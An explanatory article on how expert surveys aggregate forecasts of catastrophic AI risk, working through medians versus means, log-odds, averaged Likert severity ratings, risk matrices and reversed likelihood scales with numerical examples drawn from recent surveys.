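# How aggregation rules in expert surveys treat rare, catastrophic AI outcomes

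## What an aggregation rule does to a panel's answers

An expert survey on artificial intelligence puts the same questions to many specialists, then uses a procedure called an aggregation rule to condense their answers into a few numbers for publication. The rule might be to average the answers or to pick the middle one. The choice hardly matters when the experts more or less agree, but it matters a great deal for a tail scenario, which is an outcome that most of the panel thinks improbable and that would do extreme harm if it happened. A few experts may give estimates hundreds of times higher than everyone else's, and the rule determines how much those estimates affect the published numbers.

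### Why surveys put AI catastrophe to experts

Human extinction caused by AI is the most extreme tail scenario in these surveys, and it drew wide public debate in September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He thought Anthropic and its competitors were not developing AI responsibly (Huamani, 2026). His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (keeping AI systems to the aims their developers intend), backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger was referring to future systems; he considered current risks low and tied the danger to a lack of proper safeguards, according to Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing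 ‘All Humans’* (2026).

People in the AI industry call a number like Hubinger's a p(doom), short for the probability of doom. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects several. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy says 99.99%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, says 10% to 20%. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, gives no figure and says only that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some of these people use doom to mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control. Some of the warnings that week also came without a number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control. Listeners may interpret that phrase as anything from 1%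 to 40%.

Critics replied that the numbers have no empirical basis. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, pointed out that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a track record of predicting one. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and contrasted it with the odds of dying in a plane crash, which rest on a century of safety records. She also argued that combining many baseless numbers, as surveys do, yields only a single baseless number. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on such figures. Hinton himself says that anyone who offers such a figure is making a wild guess.

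People ask experts about the risk of AI catastrophe because, as the critics rightly say, the data is missing. There is no history of repeated events to count, as an insurer counts house fires. Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* for going beyond probabilities, but accepts that subjective expert judgment may be the best evidence available. Governments will decide how strictly to regulate AI whether or not they have a good estimate, and a survey at least records the experts' guesses and how much they disagree.

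Small probabilities also matter when the harm is this large. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) calculates that if researchers could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. So a survey that cannot distinguish 0.1% from 1% loses information a government would want.

Experts' estimates of catastrophic AI risk differ widely. Lohn cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a group of concerned experts put it at 25%, which is 250 times as high. Shendruk reports that in a 2022 forecasting exercise with 169 participants, estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0% to about 75% in nearly every group.

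The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by having them state a measurable outcome and a deadline, and then checking whether the outcome occurred by then. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, observes that this is "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is the death of everyone. Similarly, researchers can test an aggregation rule on elections or on smaller AI accidents, but they cannot score it on extinction, so its use there rests partly on argument and partly on evidence from other kinds of question.

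### Ratings, probabilities and odds

Surveys mainly collect answers as Likert ratings or probabilities. A Likert rating is an answer on a short ordered scale, such as 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The numbers only rank the answers, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. A probability has a fixed meaning, so an expert who answers 0.1% considers the catastrophe as likely as drawing the one marked ticket from a box of a thousand.

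Odds express a probability p as the ratio p/(1-p), the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 0.1% corresponds to odds of 1 to 999, and 50% to odds of 1 to 1. Log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. With natural logarithms, 0.1% becomes -6.91, 1% becomes -4.60 and 50% becomes 0.

On the log-odds scale, the same evidence moves a probability by the same amount wherever it started. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of people and a test that is ten times more likely to come up positive for the sick than for the healthy. A positive result multiplies a patient's odds of having the disease by ten, from 1:999 to 10:999, which raises the probability to about 1%. For someone who started at 50%, the same result moves the odds from 1:1 to 10:1, a probability of about 91%.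 The same evidence moved the first patient by 0.9 percentage points and the second by 41, but it moved both by 2.3 in log-odds.

If one expert puts the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 1%, moving the first to the second's estimate would take evidence about ten times as likely to appear if the catastrophe will happen as if it won't. Yet the two estimates can look almost equal on a bar chart of percentages. For this reason, some surveyors average the log-odds instead of the probabilities.

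### Ten experts, two summaries

Suppose a survey asks ten experts for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe by a fixed date. Nine say 0.1% and one says 50%. The highest answer is 500 times the others, a wider gap than the one between Lohn's two groups but of the same order of magnitude.

The median forecast is the middle answer when all the answers stand in order (with ten answers, the point halfway between the fifth and the sixth). Here it is 0.1%. The mean probability is the arithmetic average:

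(9 × 0.1% + 1 × 50%) / 10 = 5.09%

The one dissenting expert contributes 5 percentage points of that 5.09% mean, and the other nine together contribute 0.09. If the catastrophe is extinction, Gowers' multiplication gives about eight million expected deaths with the median and more than 400 million with the mean, from the same ten answers.

The median and the mean measure different things, so neither is wrong. The median is what a typical member of the panel believes. The mean is what a reader should believe after deciding that each of the ten members is equally likely to be right. A nine-in-ten chance that the probability is 0.1% and a one-in-ten chance that it is 50% give a total of 5.09%. A reader who suspects that the dissenter is confused will want to give that view less than a tenth of the weight, while one who suspects that the other nine have never thought hard about the question may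 want to give it more. Which rule suits a given survey depends on what kinds of error its organisers expect.

Small changes to the panel show what each summary responds to.

| Answers of the ten experts | Median forecast | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nine say 0.1%, one says 50% | 0.1% | 5.09% |
| Nine say 0.1%, one says 99% | 0.1% | 9.99% |
| Nine say 0.01%, one says 50% | 0.01% | 5.009% |
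| Six say 0.1%, four say 50% | 0.1% | 20.06% |
| Four say 0.1%, six say 50% | 50% | 30.04% |

The dissenter can go from 50% to near certainty without moving the median. But when the other nine change their minds substantially and cut their estimates tenfold, the mean falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The median follows the majority, so it is higher than the mean when the majority is alarmed. The last row shows such a case, contrary to the common impression that the median is always the lower, more soothing number.

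Readers of real surveys often get only one of these columns. AI Impacts, a research group, runs a large survey of AI researchers, with rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its methods *FAQ*. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that half of the respondents in the 2023 round gave a probability of 5% or more that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. From that result alone, the mean could be anywhere from 2.5% (if half the panel answered 5% and the rest zero) to about 52% (if half answered 100% and the rest just under 5%).

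Comparing surveys is harder still. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey of AI experts. In the May and June 2026 round, the median expert gave a 0.08% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 if AI progresses slowly, and a 1% chance if it progresses rapidly. Scribner reproduces a chart from a different expert study, by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, which puts the likelihood of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5%. Some of that gap surely comes from wording, since "catastrophic harm" can cover far less than the death of a tenth of humanity. Some may come from who answered and from the aggregation rule, but the two figures alone do not show how much.

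The dissenter's 50% could also mean several things. Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die with three visible faces, one with a star and two blank. The strength of the evidence for a star on the next roll is 1/6, because only one of the six faces is known to have one. The likelihood of a star is 1/3, because a third of the visible faces have one. The plausibility of a star is 4/6, because up to four faces might have one. All three numbers are defensible given the same evidence, and an expert who answers a loosely worded question may have any of them in mind.

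Lohn proposes splitting each expert's view into certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance, with the three adding up to one. The probability is then C/(C+N), which leaves out ignorance. An expert with strong evidence on both sides, say 0.4 for and 0.4 against, gives a probability of 50%. So does an expert with 0.001 for and 0.001 against, who knows next to nothing. Both aggregation rules treat these two experts as identical, although a policymaker would probably want to question them differently. Lohn suggests asking every expert only two more questions, how strong the evidence for the outcome is and how strong the evidence against it is. He concedes that the answers would still be attempts to quantify the unknowable.

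### Where a tail estimate gets lost

Pooling is one step of a survey. The organisers first choose a response scale, such as five boxes or a free percentage. They then word the question, fix a deadline, define what counts as a catastrophe and collect the answers. They may run further rounds by the Delphi method, in which experts see anonymous summaries of the others' answers and can revise their own. After that they pool the answers with an aggregation rule, sometimes adjust the pooled number to correct for a suspected bias, and report the result. Many surveys leave out the extra rounds or the adjustment.

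A survey's answer scale can be too coarse to record a minority's estimate. Suppose the lowest box on the form is "under 5%", nine experts believe the probability of a catastrophe is 0.01%, and the tenth believes it is 4%. All ten tick the same box. The tenth expert thinks the catastrophe is 400 times more likely than the others do, but no later calculation can recover this difference because the data don't include it.

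A dissenting estimate can also shrink between survey rounds. If the dissenter in the ten-expert panel sees that the median is 0.1% and revises 50% down to 5%, the mean drops from 5.09% to 0.59% while the median stays at 0.1%. The revision may be an improvement, if the others' reasons persuaded the dissenter, or it may be deference to the majority. The final answers are the same in either case, so to tell which happened, organisers have to keep the first-round answers and ask why people changed them.

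A summary can also leave out an estimate that remained through every round of the survey, as when a report gives only a median of 0.1%. This loss is the easiest to fix, because anyone with the individual answers can quickly compute another summary.

Surveys can also err in the opposite direction and show a tail risk that few or none of the experts believe in. This can happen when experts with low estimates are more likely to decline the survey. Scientific American reported that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, one of about 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts invited, read the questions and declined because he thought they took the existential threat for granted. If four of the nine low estimators in the example did the same, the mean of the remaining six answers would be 8.4%, although nobody had changed their mind. Careless answers can have a similar effect. Suppose ten experts all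 believe the probability is 0.1%, but one enters 50% to mean "no idea". The mean is again 5.09%, and the ten recorded answers are identical to those of the panel with a real dissenter.

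## Averaging ratings of likelihood and severity

Many expert surveys collect Likert ratings instead of probabilities and publish the average. Experts can fill in a five-point scale quickly, and the averages for dozens of risks fit on one chart. But averaging treats every step on the scale as equal, while one step can represent thousands of times more harm than another. This distorts the ratings of tail scenarios most, because nearly all of their importance comes from the harm represented by the top step.

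Consider two risks, A and B, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Risk A is certain to turn out at level 3. Risk B has a 50% chance of turning out at level 1 and a 50% chance of turning out at level 5. A's average is 3, and so is B's:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3

Someone who sees only the averages will think the two risks equally serious, although only B can be catastrophic.

How far apart two severity ratings really are depends on what the levels stand for. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) sets thresholds for each level in ten areas of harm, ranging from deaths to loss of privacy. This MIT and University of Queensland study is the source of the 21.5% in Scribner's chart. The table shows two of the areas.

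| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2, minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4, severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5, catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |

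On this scale, risk A kills at most 99 people. Risk B kills nobody half the time and more than a million people the other half, so its expected death toll is above 500,000, at least 5,000 times A's.

The same can happen with a smaller chance of catastrophe than B's 50%. A risk with a 10% chance of level 5, a 70% chance of level 3 and a 20% chance of level 2 also averages exactly 3. The chance of a million deaths raises the average by 0.2 and the chance of a minor outcome lowers it by 0.2, but the expected toll is still above 100,000 deaths.

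The average rating is still a fair description of a typical order of magnitude, and one extreme answer can't move it far. In the money column, each level is roughly 100 times as costly as the one below, so a rating of k stands for about 10^(2k+1) dollars: $1,000 at level 1, $10 million at level 3 and $100 billion at level 5. Averaging the ratings therefore amounts to averaging the logarithms of the losses. For both A and B, the result converts back to $10 million. But B's expected loss is $50 billion, and a government needs that figure to decide how much to spend on prevention.

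Experts' ratings can understate the tail even before they are averaged, because people tend to avoid the ends of a scale. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a blog post, reports an analysis by Douglas Hubbard, a critic of scoring methods, in which 75% of answers on a five-point scale were 3 or 4. Krisper's *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) mentions the workaround of adding a still more extreme level so that people become willing to use the one below it. An expert who believes in risk B but may tick only one box might well compromise on 3, and the data would then not show that a catastrophe was possible.

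### The 2026 Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues avoided that problem by having each expert spread 100 percentage points over the five levels. Their panel of 272 experts from 37 countries answered in three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems pursuing their own goals, over the five years to 2030. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

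The experts rated each risk under two scenarios. In the first, business as usual, organisations and governments carry on as they are and add no further AI-specific safeguards. In the second, pragmatic mitigations, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left those efforts vague, and acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies.

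The study reports both the mean severity and the probability of level 5, so readers can check what the mean alone would not show. The table lists the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the average severity level when no catastrophe happens.

| Risk | Mean severity | Probability of catastrophe | Mean severity without catastrophe |
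|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 3.08 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 3.09 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 3.19 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 3.13 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 3.21 |

"Dangerous capabilities" means AI systems able to do mass harm, for example through deception or weapons design. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems to get ahead. The two risks have the same mean, but the panel thought a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities was about 5 percentage points more likely. The mean for false information is only 0.05 lower than for dangerous capabilities, yet its probability of catastrophe is little more than half as high. When no catastrophe happens, false information is the worse risk, at 3.21 against 3.08. This steadier harm brings its mean close to that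 of a risk with a much heavier tail.

Competitive dynamics also has a higher mean severity than power centralisation but a lower probability of catastrophe. In principle the two measures could disagree far more, since a mean of 3.49 is compatible with any probability of catastrophe from zero (with 51% at level 3 and 49% at level 4) to 62% (with the other 38% at level 1).

Some of these gaps are within the study's margin of error. The 95% interval for catastrophe from dangerous capabilities runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, and the one for competitive dynamics from 12.0% to 21.6%, so the order of those two is uncertain. The two risks also had different raters. Of the 272 experts, 120 claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities and 68 in competitive dynamics, and the first group may be more worried in general. The gap between dangerous capabilities and false information is better supported, although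 those intervals also overlap slightly.

The effect of policy also looks different on the two measures. With pragmatic mitigations, the mean severity of every risk fell by between 0.36 and 0.53 points, which would suggest that safeguards help about equally against all of them. But the probability of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell from about 17% to 7%, while for power centralisation it fell only from 18% to 11%. For environmental harm, which is not among the top five risks by mean severity, the probability was 12%, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. Someone deciding where to spend effort would learn much more from these probabilities than from the similar drops in mean severity.

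The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of catastrophe under business as usual. Even with mitigations, all 24 stayed at 5% or more. Those numbers are much higher than the Forecasting Research Institute's medians, no doubt largely because a loss of $100 billion is enough to count as a catastrophe here. Saeri and colleagues make the same point about earlier forecasting tournaments, where the threshold was 800 million deaths and the probabilities were between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.

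Level 5 therefore covers an enormous range. A disaster that kills 1.1 million people gets the same rating as one that kills everybody, although the second is more than 7,000 times as deadly. The other areas of harm widen the range further. Level 5 for democratic norms is global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in, and Saeri and colleagues concede that lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Pilot testers also found the original financial threshold of $10 billion too low, since some risks already do more damage than that every year. The team raised it to $100 billion, which left a loss of $50 billion without a level. So the probability of level 5 is a better guide to the tail than the mean is, but readers can't tell from it how much of that probability is extinction.

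Experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, more than about any other part of the scale. Because their expected-harm scores still clustered around "substantial", the mean rating made the panel look more united than it was.

MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, a web display of the results, sorts the risks by the figure for catastrophe unless the visitor switches to mean severity. This is a sensible default, but the display describes that figure as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic", which could mislead readers. The 21.5% is an average of probabilities, so it does not mean that about a fifth of the experts expect a catastrophe.

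The other display, MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, plots the mean severity of each risk against the combined probability of levels 3, 4 and 5. Risks A and B would both have a mean severity of 3, but the combined probability would be 100% for A and 50% for B, so A would be nearer the corner that the chart marks for immediate attention. The combined probability was meant to capture serious harm, but it gives a level 3 outcome as much weight as a level 5 one. Here it ranks A, with at most 99 deaths, above B, with half a million expected.

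### Averaging the parts of a scenario

An older survey collected only ratings and averaged them twice, first across people and then across the parts of a scenario. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) divided the future of AI into 14 dimensions, such as the speed of progress and the number of organisations that would hold the technology. Each dimension had three or four possible conditions, 47 in all. The survey collected 79 sets of ratings of the conditions' likelihood and 42 of their impact. Many experts found impact harder to judge because it required more speculation, which may explain the lower number.

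The published scores run from 0 to 1. A fast takeoff, in which a system of roughly human ability improves itself into a superintelligence within minutes, hours or days, had the highest impact score, 0.88. An AI arms race between countries came next with 0.86.

To build scenarios, Kilian and colleagues paired conditions and averaged their scores. Human-level general AI scored 0.74 for impact and 0.51 for likelihood, and a competitive takeoff scored 0.50 and 0.55, so the pair gets an impact of 0.62 and a likelihood of 0.53. After removing redundant and inconsistent combinations, they had 1,120 pairs, which a clustering algorithm sorted into four groups with similar values. They wrote a scenario around each group. In the most dangerous scenario, Emergence, a fast takeoff happens within 20 years inside a secretive company or government programme during an arms race. They judged it somewhat unlikely,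 with very high impact.

If the likelihood scores are probabilities, the pairing rule overstates the likelihood of nearly every pair. Fast takeoff scored 0.45, and centralised diffusion, in which one laboratory or government programme keeps the system to itself, scored 0.38. Their average is 0.415, but two outcomes can't be more likely together than the less likely one is alone, so the pair can't be more than 38% likely. If the two were independent, the probability would be 0.45 × 0.38, or about 17%. The same problem arises whenever the two scores differ, because their average is always higher than the smaller one.

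The overstatement gets worse as conditions are added to a scenario. With a timeline under 20 years (0.42) and an arms race (0.67) included, the four scores average 48%, but the probability that all four conditions hold is 4.8% if they are independent. They probably aren't, since an arms race would encourage both haste and secrecy. The true figure may therefore be much higher, though it can't exceed 38%, the lowest of the four scores.

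Averaging makes the combined scenario look more probable than it can be, but it errs in the other direction on impact. Fast takeoff at 0.88 and centralised diffusion at 0.75 average 0.815, so a fast takeoff in the hands of a single laboratory looks less serious than a fast takeoff in general. That could be true if central control made the system safer. But respondents gave centralised diffusion one of the higher impact scores in the survey, and the formula would lower the result for any condition paired with fast takeoff that scored below 0.88, regardless of how the two interacted.

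Kilian and colleagues' answer to this is that the scores are rankings. They told participants to place each condition on a spectrum, and they say the project did not aim to predict any particular path. The scores are consistent with this. The three timelines (under 20 years, 20 to 40 years, and over 40 years) scored 0.42, 0.66 and 0.43, which add up to 1.51, too much for probabilities of periods that hardly overlap.

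But the paper often treats the scores as percentages. It puts the arrival of advanced AI in 20 to 40 years "at 66 percent", and describes several parts of Emergence as at or below 50 percent probability. If the scores are rankings, 0.415 doesn't violate the laws of probability, but it isn't the likelihood of the pair either, and such averages give little basis for calling a scenario "somewhat unlikely". This matters less for the paper's main purpose, because sorting conditions into groups so that planners can imagine different futures takes only a rough measure of similarity, but readers should not quote the scores as odds.

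### Whether ratings may be averaged at all

Statisticians have argued about averaging ratings for decades. The case against it goes back to the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who, as Krisper summarises, classified scales by the operations they allow. A nominal scale only distinguishes kinds, such as apples and pears. An ordinal scale puts things in order. On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, differences are also meaningful, and on a ratio scale, such as weight or probability, so are ratios. Likert ratings are ordinal, so Stevens' rules don't allow adding them, which averaging requires.

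Which risk has the higher average can depend on how the levels are numbered. The five levels of an ordinal scale don't have to be 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, because any rising numbers keep the same order. Krisper lists 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 among the numberings that risk assessors use. With those, risk A averages 4 and risk B averages 8.5. With 1, 4, 6, 7 and 8, A averages 6 and B averages 4.5.

| Numbers for the five levels | Average of risk A | Average of risk B |
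|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 4 | 8.5 |
| 1, 4, 6, 7, 8 | 6 | 4.5 |

Changing only the numbers assigned to the levels can make the two risks tie, make B rank as worse, or make A rank as worse. The probability of the top level stays at zero for A and 50% for B.

Defenders of averaging reply that it works in practice. Studies since the 1930s have found that common statistical tests usually give the right answer on rating data even when the data violate the tests' assumptions. Defenders also argue that the sum of answers to many related questions behaves more like a proper measurement than the answer to any single question. *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses*, an article for psychologists, distinguishes two issues that this argument tends to conflate: what the numbers represent, which was Stevens' concern, and whether the data satisfy a test's assumptions.

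Liddell and Kruschke, in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, dispute even the practical defence. In three leading psychology journals, they found that every article that mentioned Likert scales and analysed ordinal data had treated the ratings as ordinary measurements. They show that this can produce false differences, miss real ones, and even reverse which of two groups has the higher average. An analyst who works only with the averages can't reliably detect these errors. Liddell and Kruschke recommend ordered-probit models instead, which assume that each answer reflects a position on a hidden continuous scale and estimate the points at which people switch from one rating to the next.

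Neither side's advice is quite enough for surveys of catastrophic risk. The practical defence suits a question such as whether two groups of patients rate a treatment differently. Readers of an AI survey want to know how likely the worst outcome is and how bad it would be, and they can't learn either from a test of the difference between 3.49 and 3.44, even if the test is valid. These surveys also usually have one question per risk, so the point about adding up many questions doesn't help them. An ordered-probit model would estimate the spacing of the boxes from the pattern of answers, but it wouldn't estimate how many people die at each level.

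If a scale has stated thresholds, like that of Saeri and colleagues, an analyst can replace each level with an amount of harm and average those amounts instead of the ratings. This works well up to level 4. Level 5 has no upper limit, so the result depends on the figure the analyst chooses for it. The 21.5% probability of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities would add $21.5 billion to the expected loss if every such catastrophe cost $100 billion, and $2.15 trillion if every one cost $10 trillion. The analyst can't tell from the experts' answers which figure is closer to the truth.

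### Risk matrices

A survey that collects both likelihood and severity has to combine them, usually with a risk matrix. This is a grid with likelihood along one side, severity along the other, and a category such as low, medium or high in each cell. Governments, hospitals and engineering firms all use them. The matrix in the American military standard 882C, which Krisper reproduces, has five levels of frequency and four of severity. It rates a catastrophic but improbable hazard as medium, the same as a negligible but frequent one. An improbable event can't be rated above medium on this grid, however many people it would kill.

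The risk analyst Tony Cox is the best-known critic of risk matrices. Krisper retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under the military standard, both could count as frequent, so the smaller leak, whose severity is negligible, is rated a medium risk and the larger one a high risk. But the smaller leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the larger one.

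Cox also argued that matrices can do worse than chance when severe hazards are rarer than mild ones. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain his model. Risk is frequency times severity, and frequency falls as severity rises:

frequency = z − severity

The matrix rates frequency and severity as either low or high. Two lows make a low risk, two highs make a high risk, and one of each makes a medium risk. Suppose z, the sum of a hazard's frequency and severity, is 0.75, and the line between low and high is at 0.5. A hazard with severity 0.6 then has a frequency of 0.15, and its risk, the product of the two, is 0.09. The matrix rates it medium. A hazard with severity 0.4 has a frequency of 0.35 and a risk of 0.14, but the matrix rates it low. In this example, every medium hazard carries less risk than every low one,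 so picking at random between a medium and a low hazard would identify the riskier one more often than the matrix does.

In the fuel example, and for the severe hazard in this one, the matrix overstates the risk from the rarer, more severe event. A mean of ratings tends to understate it. A matrix can also understate the risk from rare, severe events, because its top severity category has no upper limit and its lowest likelihood category may group very different probabilities together. Whether it overstates or understates the risk depends on where the category boundaries fall.

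Vatanpour and colleagues tested the worse-than-chance claim on real data about 12 infections that Canadian patients could catch from donated blood. The infections fitted Cox's condition well, with a rank correlation of −0.81 between frequency and severity, but the matrix still put them in the right categories. The Epstein-Barr virus, rated medium, had a risk score of 90, and no infection rated low scored above 3. To produce the reversal that Cox described, the researchers had to invent hazards along a curve fitted to the data. Two of these, with scores of 0.21 and 0.50, were rated medium, while a real virus with a fitted score of 10 was rated low.

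The researchers took this as limited confirmation of Cox's claim and advised against abandoning matrices. They used one small dataset and assigned the severity scores by judgment, and the matrix had logarithmic scales on both axes, which probably helped. But they did find a lot of compression, with risks in the low category ranging from 0.003 to 3, a factor of a thousand.

Logarithmic scales are the most useful fix available. Krisper gives one for likelihood with five boxes, whose upper limits are 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100%. On that scale 0.05% and 5% are two boxes apart, whereas a linear scale with steps of 20 percentage points would put them in the same box. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the organiser should add logarithmic ratings of likelihood and severity instead of multiplying them, and weight each rating to match the size of its scale's steps.

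Suppose a survey uses Krisper's likelihood boxes, with steps of ten, and the financial levels of Saeri and colleagues, with steps of about a hundred. A severity step then has to count double when the ratings are added. Risk A, certain and at severity level 3, scores 5 + 2 × 3 = 11. A catastrophe with a probability of 0.05% is in the second likelihood box and at severity level 5, so it scores 2 + 2 × 5 = 12. The catastrophe should rank higher, since its expected loss is at least $50 million, compared with about $10 million for risk A. Two common methods rank it lower. Multiplying the ratings gives 15 for risk A and 10 for the catastrophe, and adding them without weights gives 8 and 7.

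Krisper would still rather drop matrices and have experts estimate ranges or full distributions of harm. People who run risk workshops are less critical of matrices. Julian Talbot (2018), who sets out Cox's objections himself, finds them very effective for getting timely results from a facilitated group and for presenting data. Vatanpour and colleagues value them for starting a discussion about what could go wrong, as long as nobody bases the decision on the colours alone. That defence is reasonable for a hospital with dozens of familiar hazards and staff who can correct an implausible ranking from experience. A panel rating AI catastrophes has no such experience, so nobody is likely to notice if the matrix puts a tail scenario in the wrong cell.

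## Reversing the rating scale to bring rare scenarios forward

When a survey multiplies likelihood by severity, a catastrophe that the panel thinks unlikely can rank below nuisances that happen every week. Inverted scoring is meant to raise its rank. The organiser reverses the likelihood scale, so that on a scale from 1 to 5 the rarest scenarios score 5 and the most common score 1, and then combines the reversed score with the impact rating. This moves rare scenarios up the list, but only by treating improbability as a reason for concern, and some of the resulting rankings make no sense as rankings of risk.

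### Where the idea comes from

No published study appears to have tested inverted scoring on questions about AI. The closest technique is in scenario planning, a family of methods for preparing for several futures instead of forecasting one. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) describe the standard version, Intuitive Logics, in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*. Participants group the forces behind an issue into clusters and work out two extreme outcomes for each cluster. They then rank the clusters by how uncertain and how important their outcomes are. The top two clusters become the axes of a two-by-two grid, and participants write a story about the future for each cell.

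Reversing the likelihood scale ranks scenarios by how improbable they are, which is different from how uncertain they are. For an event that either happens or doesn't, a common measure of uncertainty is the variance, p(1-p), where p is the event's probability. The variance peaks at 0.25 when p is 50% and falls to about 0.001 when p is 0.1%. A planner who reverses the scale would therefore rank the 0.1% event above the 50% event, even though the 50% event is far more uncertain by this measure.

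Kilian and colleagues averaged the likelihood scores in their AI futures survey without reversing them, even though they urged leaders to plan for extreme AI scenarios that have any chance of happening. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024), a later paper on how AI could erode trust and shift power across society, recommends scenario mapping, simulation and exploratory foresight, but it does not use a reversed score either.

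### What reversal does to a ranking

On a scale from 1 to 5, the reversed score is 6 minus the rating r. Averaged over a panel, this gives:

mean of (6 − r) = 6 − mean of r

Suppose nine of ten experts rate a scenario's likelihood 1 and the tenth rates it 5. The mean is 1.4 and the reversed mean is 4.6. A panel in which six experts answer 1 and four answer 2 has the same two means. Averaging hides the difference between a panel with a lone dissenter and a panel without one. Reversing the scale can't restore that difference, because by itself it only reverses the order of the scenarios in the list.

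The ranking changes in a more interesting way when the organiser multiplies the reversed likelihood L by the impact I:

I × (6 − L) = 6I − I × L

The inverted product is six times the impact minus the ordinary product. So among scenarios with the same impact, the inverted ranking is the exact opposite of the ordinary one. Here are three new scenarios:

| Scenario | Likelihood | Impact | Ordinary product | Inverted product |
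|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 15 | 15 |

B goes from last place to first, but it also overtakes C, which would do just as much harm and is more likely. On Krisper's logarithmic likelihood scale, B's probability is at most 0.01% and C's is between 0.1% and 1%. If each catastrophe would cost $100 billion, B's expected loss is at most $10 million and C's is at least $100 million. A government that divided its budget according to the inverted product would spend more on B than on C.

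Multiplying the ratings without reversing the scale ranks A above B, which is the usual mistake with this method. On the financial scale of Saeri and colleagues, A's expected loss is at most $100,000, and B's could be a hundred times that. Reversing the scale puts A and B in a better order but makes the order of B and C worse.

The inverted product is an index of surprise, highest for the scenarios that would hurt most and that experts least expect. This makes it useful for deciding what a workshop should examine, since people have probably spent little time on B. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly advises government planners to concentrate on plausible, consequential and challenging scenarios, especially those that lack adequate preparation. It names a Taiwan crisis and an attack like 9/11 as events that need plans even if they seem unlikely,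 and suggests tying plans to observable triggers, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research. Watching for a trigger costs little, so a planner can do it for B without taking money from C.

Following that advice doesn't require a reversed scale, however. The advice is to prioritize scenarios that are harmful and neglected, even if they are unlikely, but it doesn't treat low likelihood as a reason to prioritize them. A survey could ask how well prepared governments are for each scenario and multiply the impact by the lack of preparation. B would then outrank C only if governments had prepared less for B than for C.

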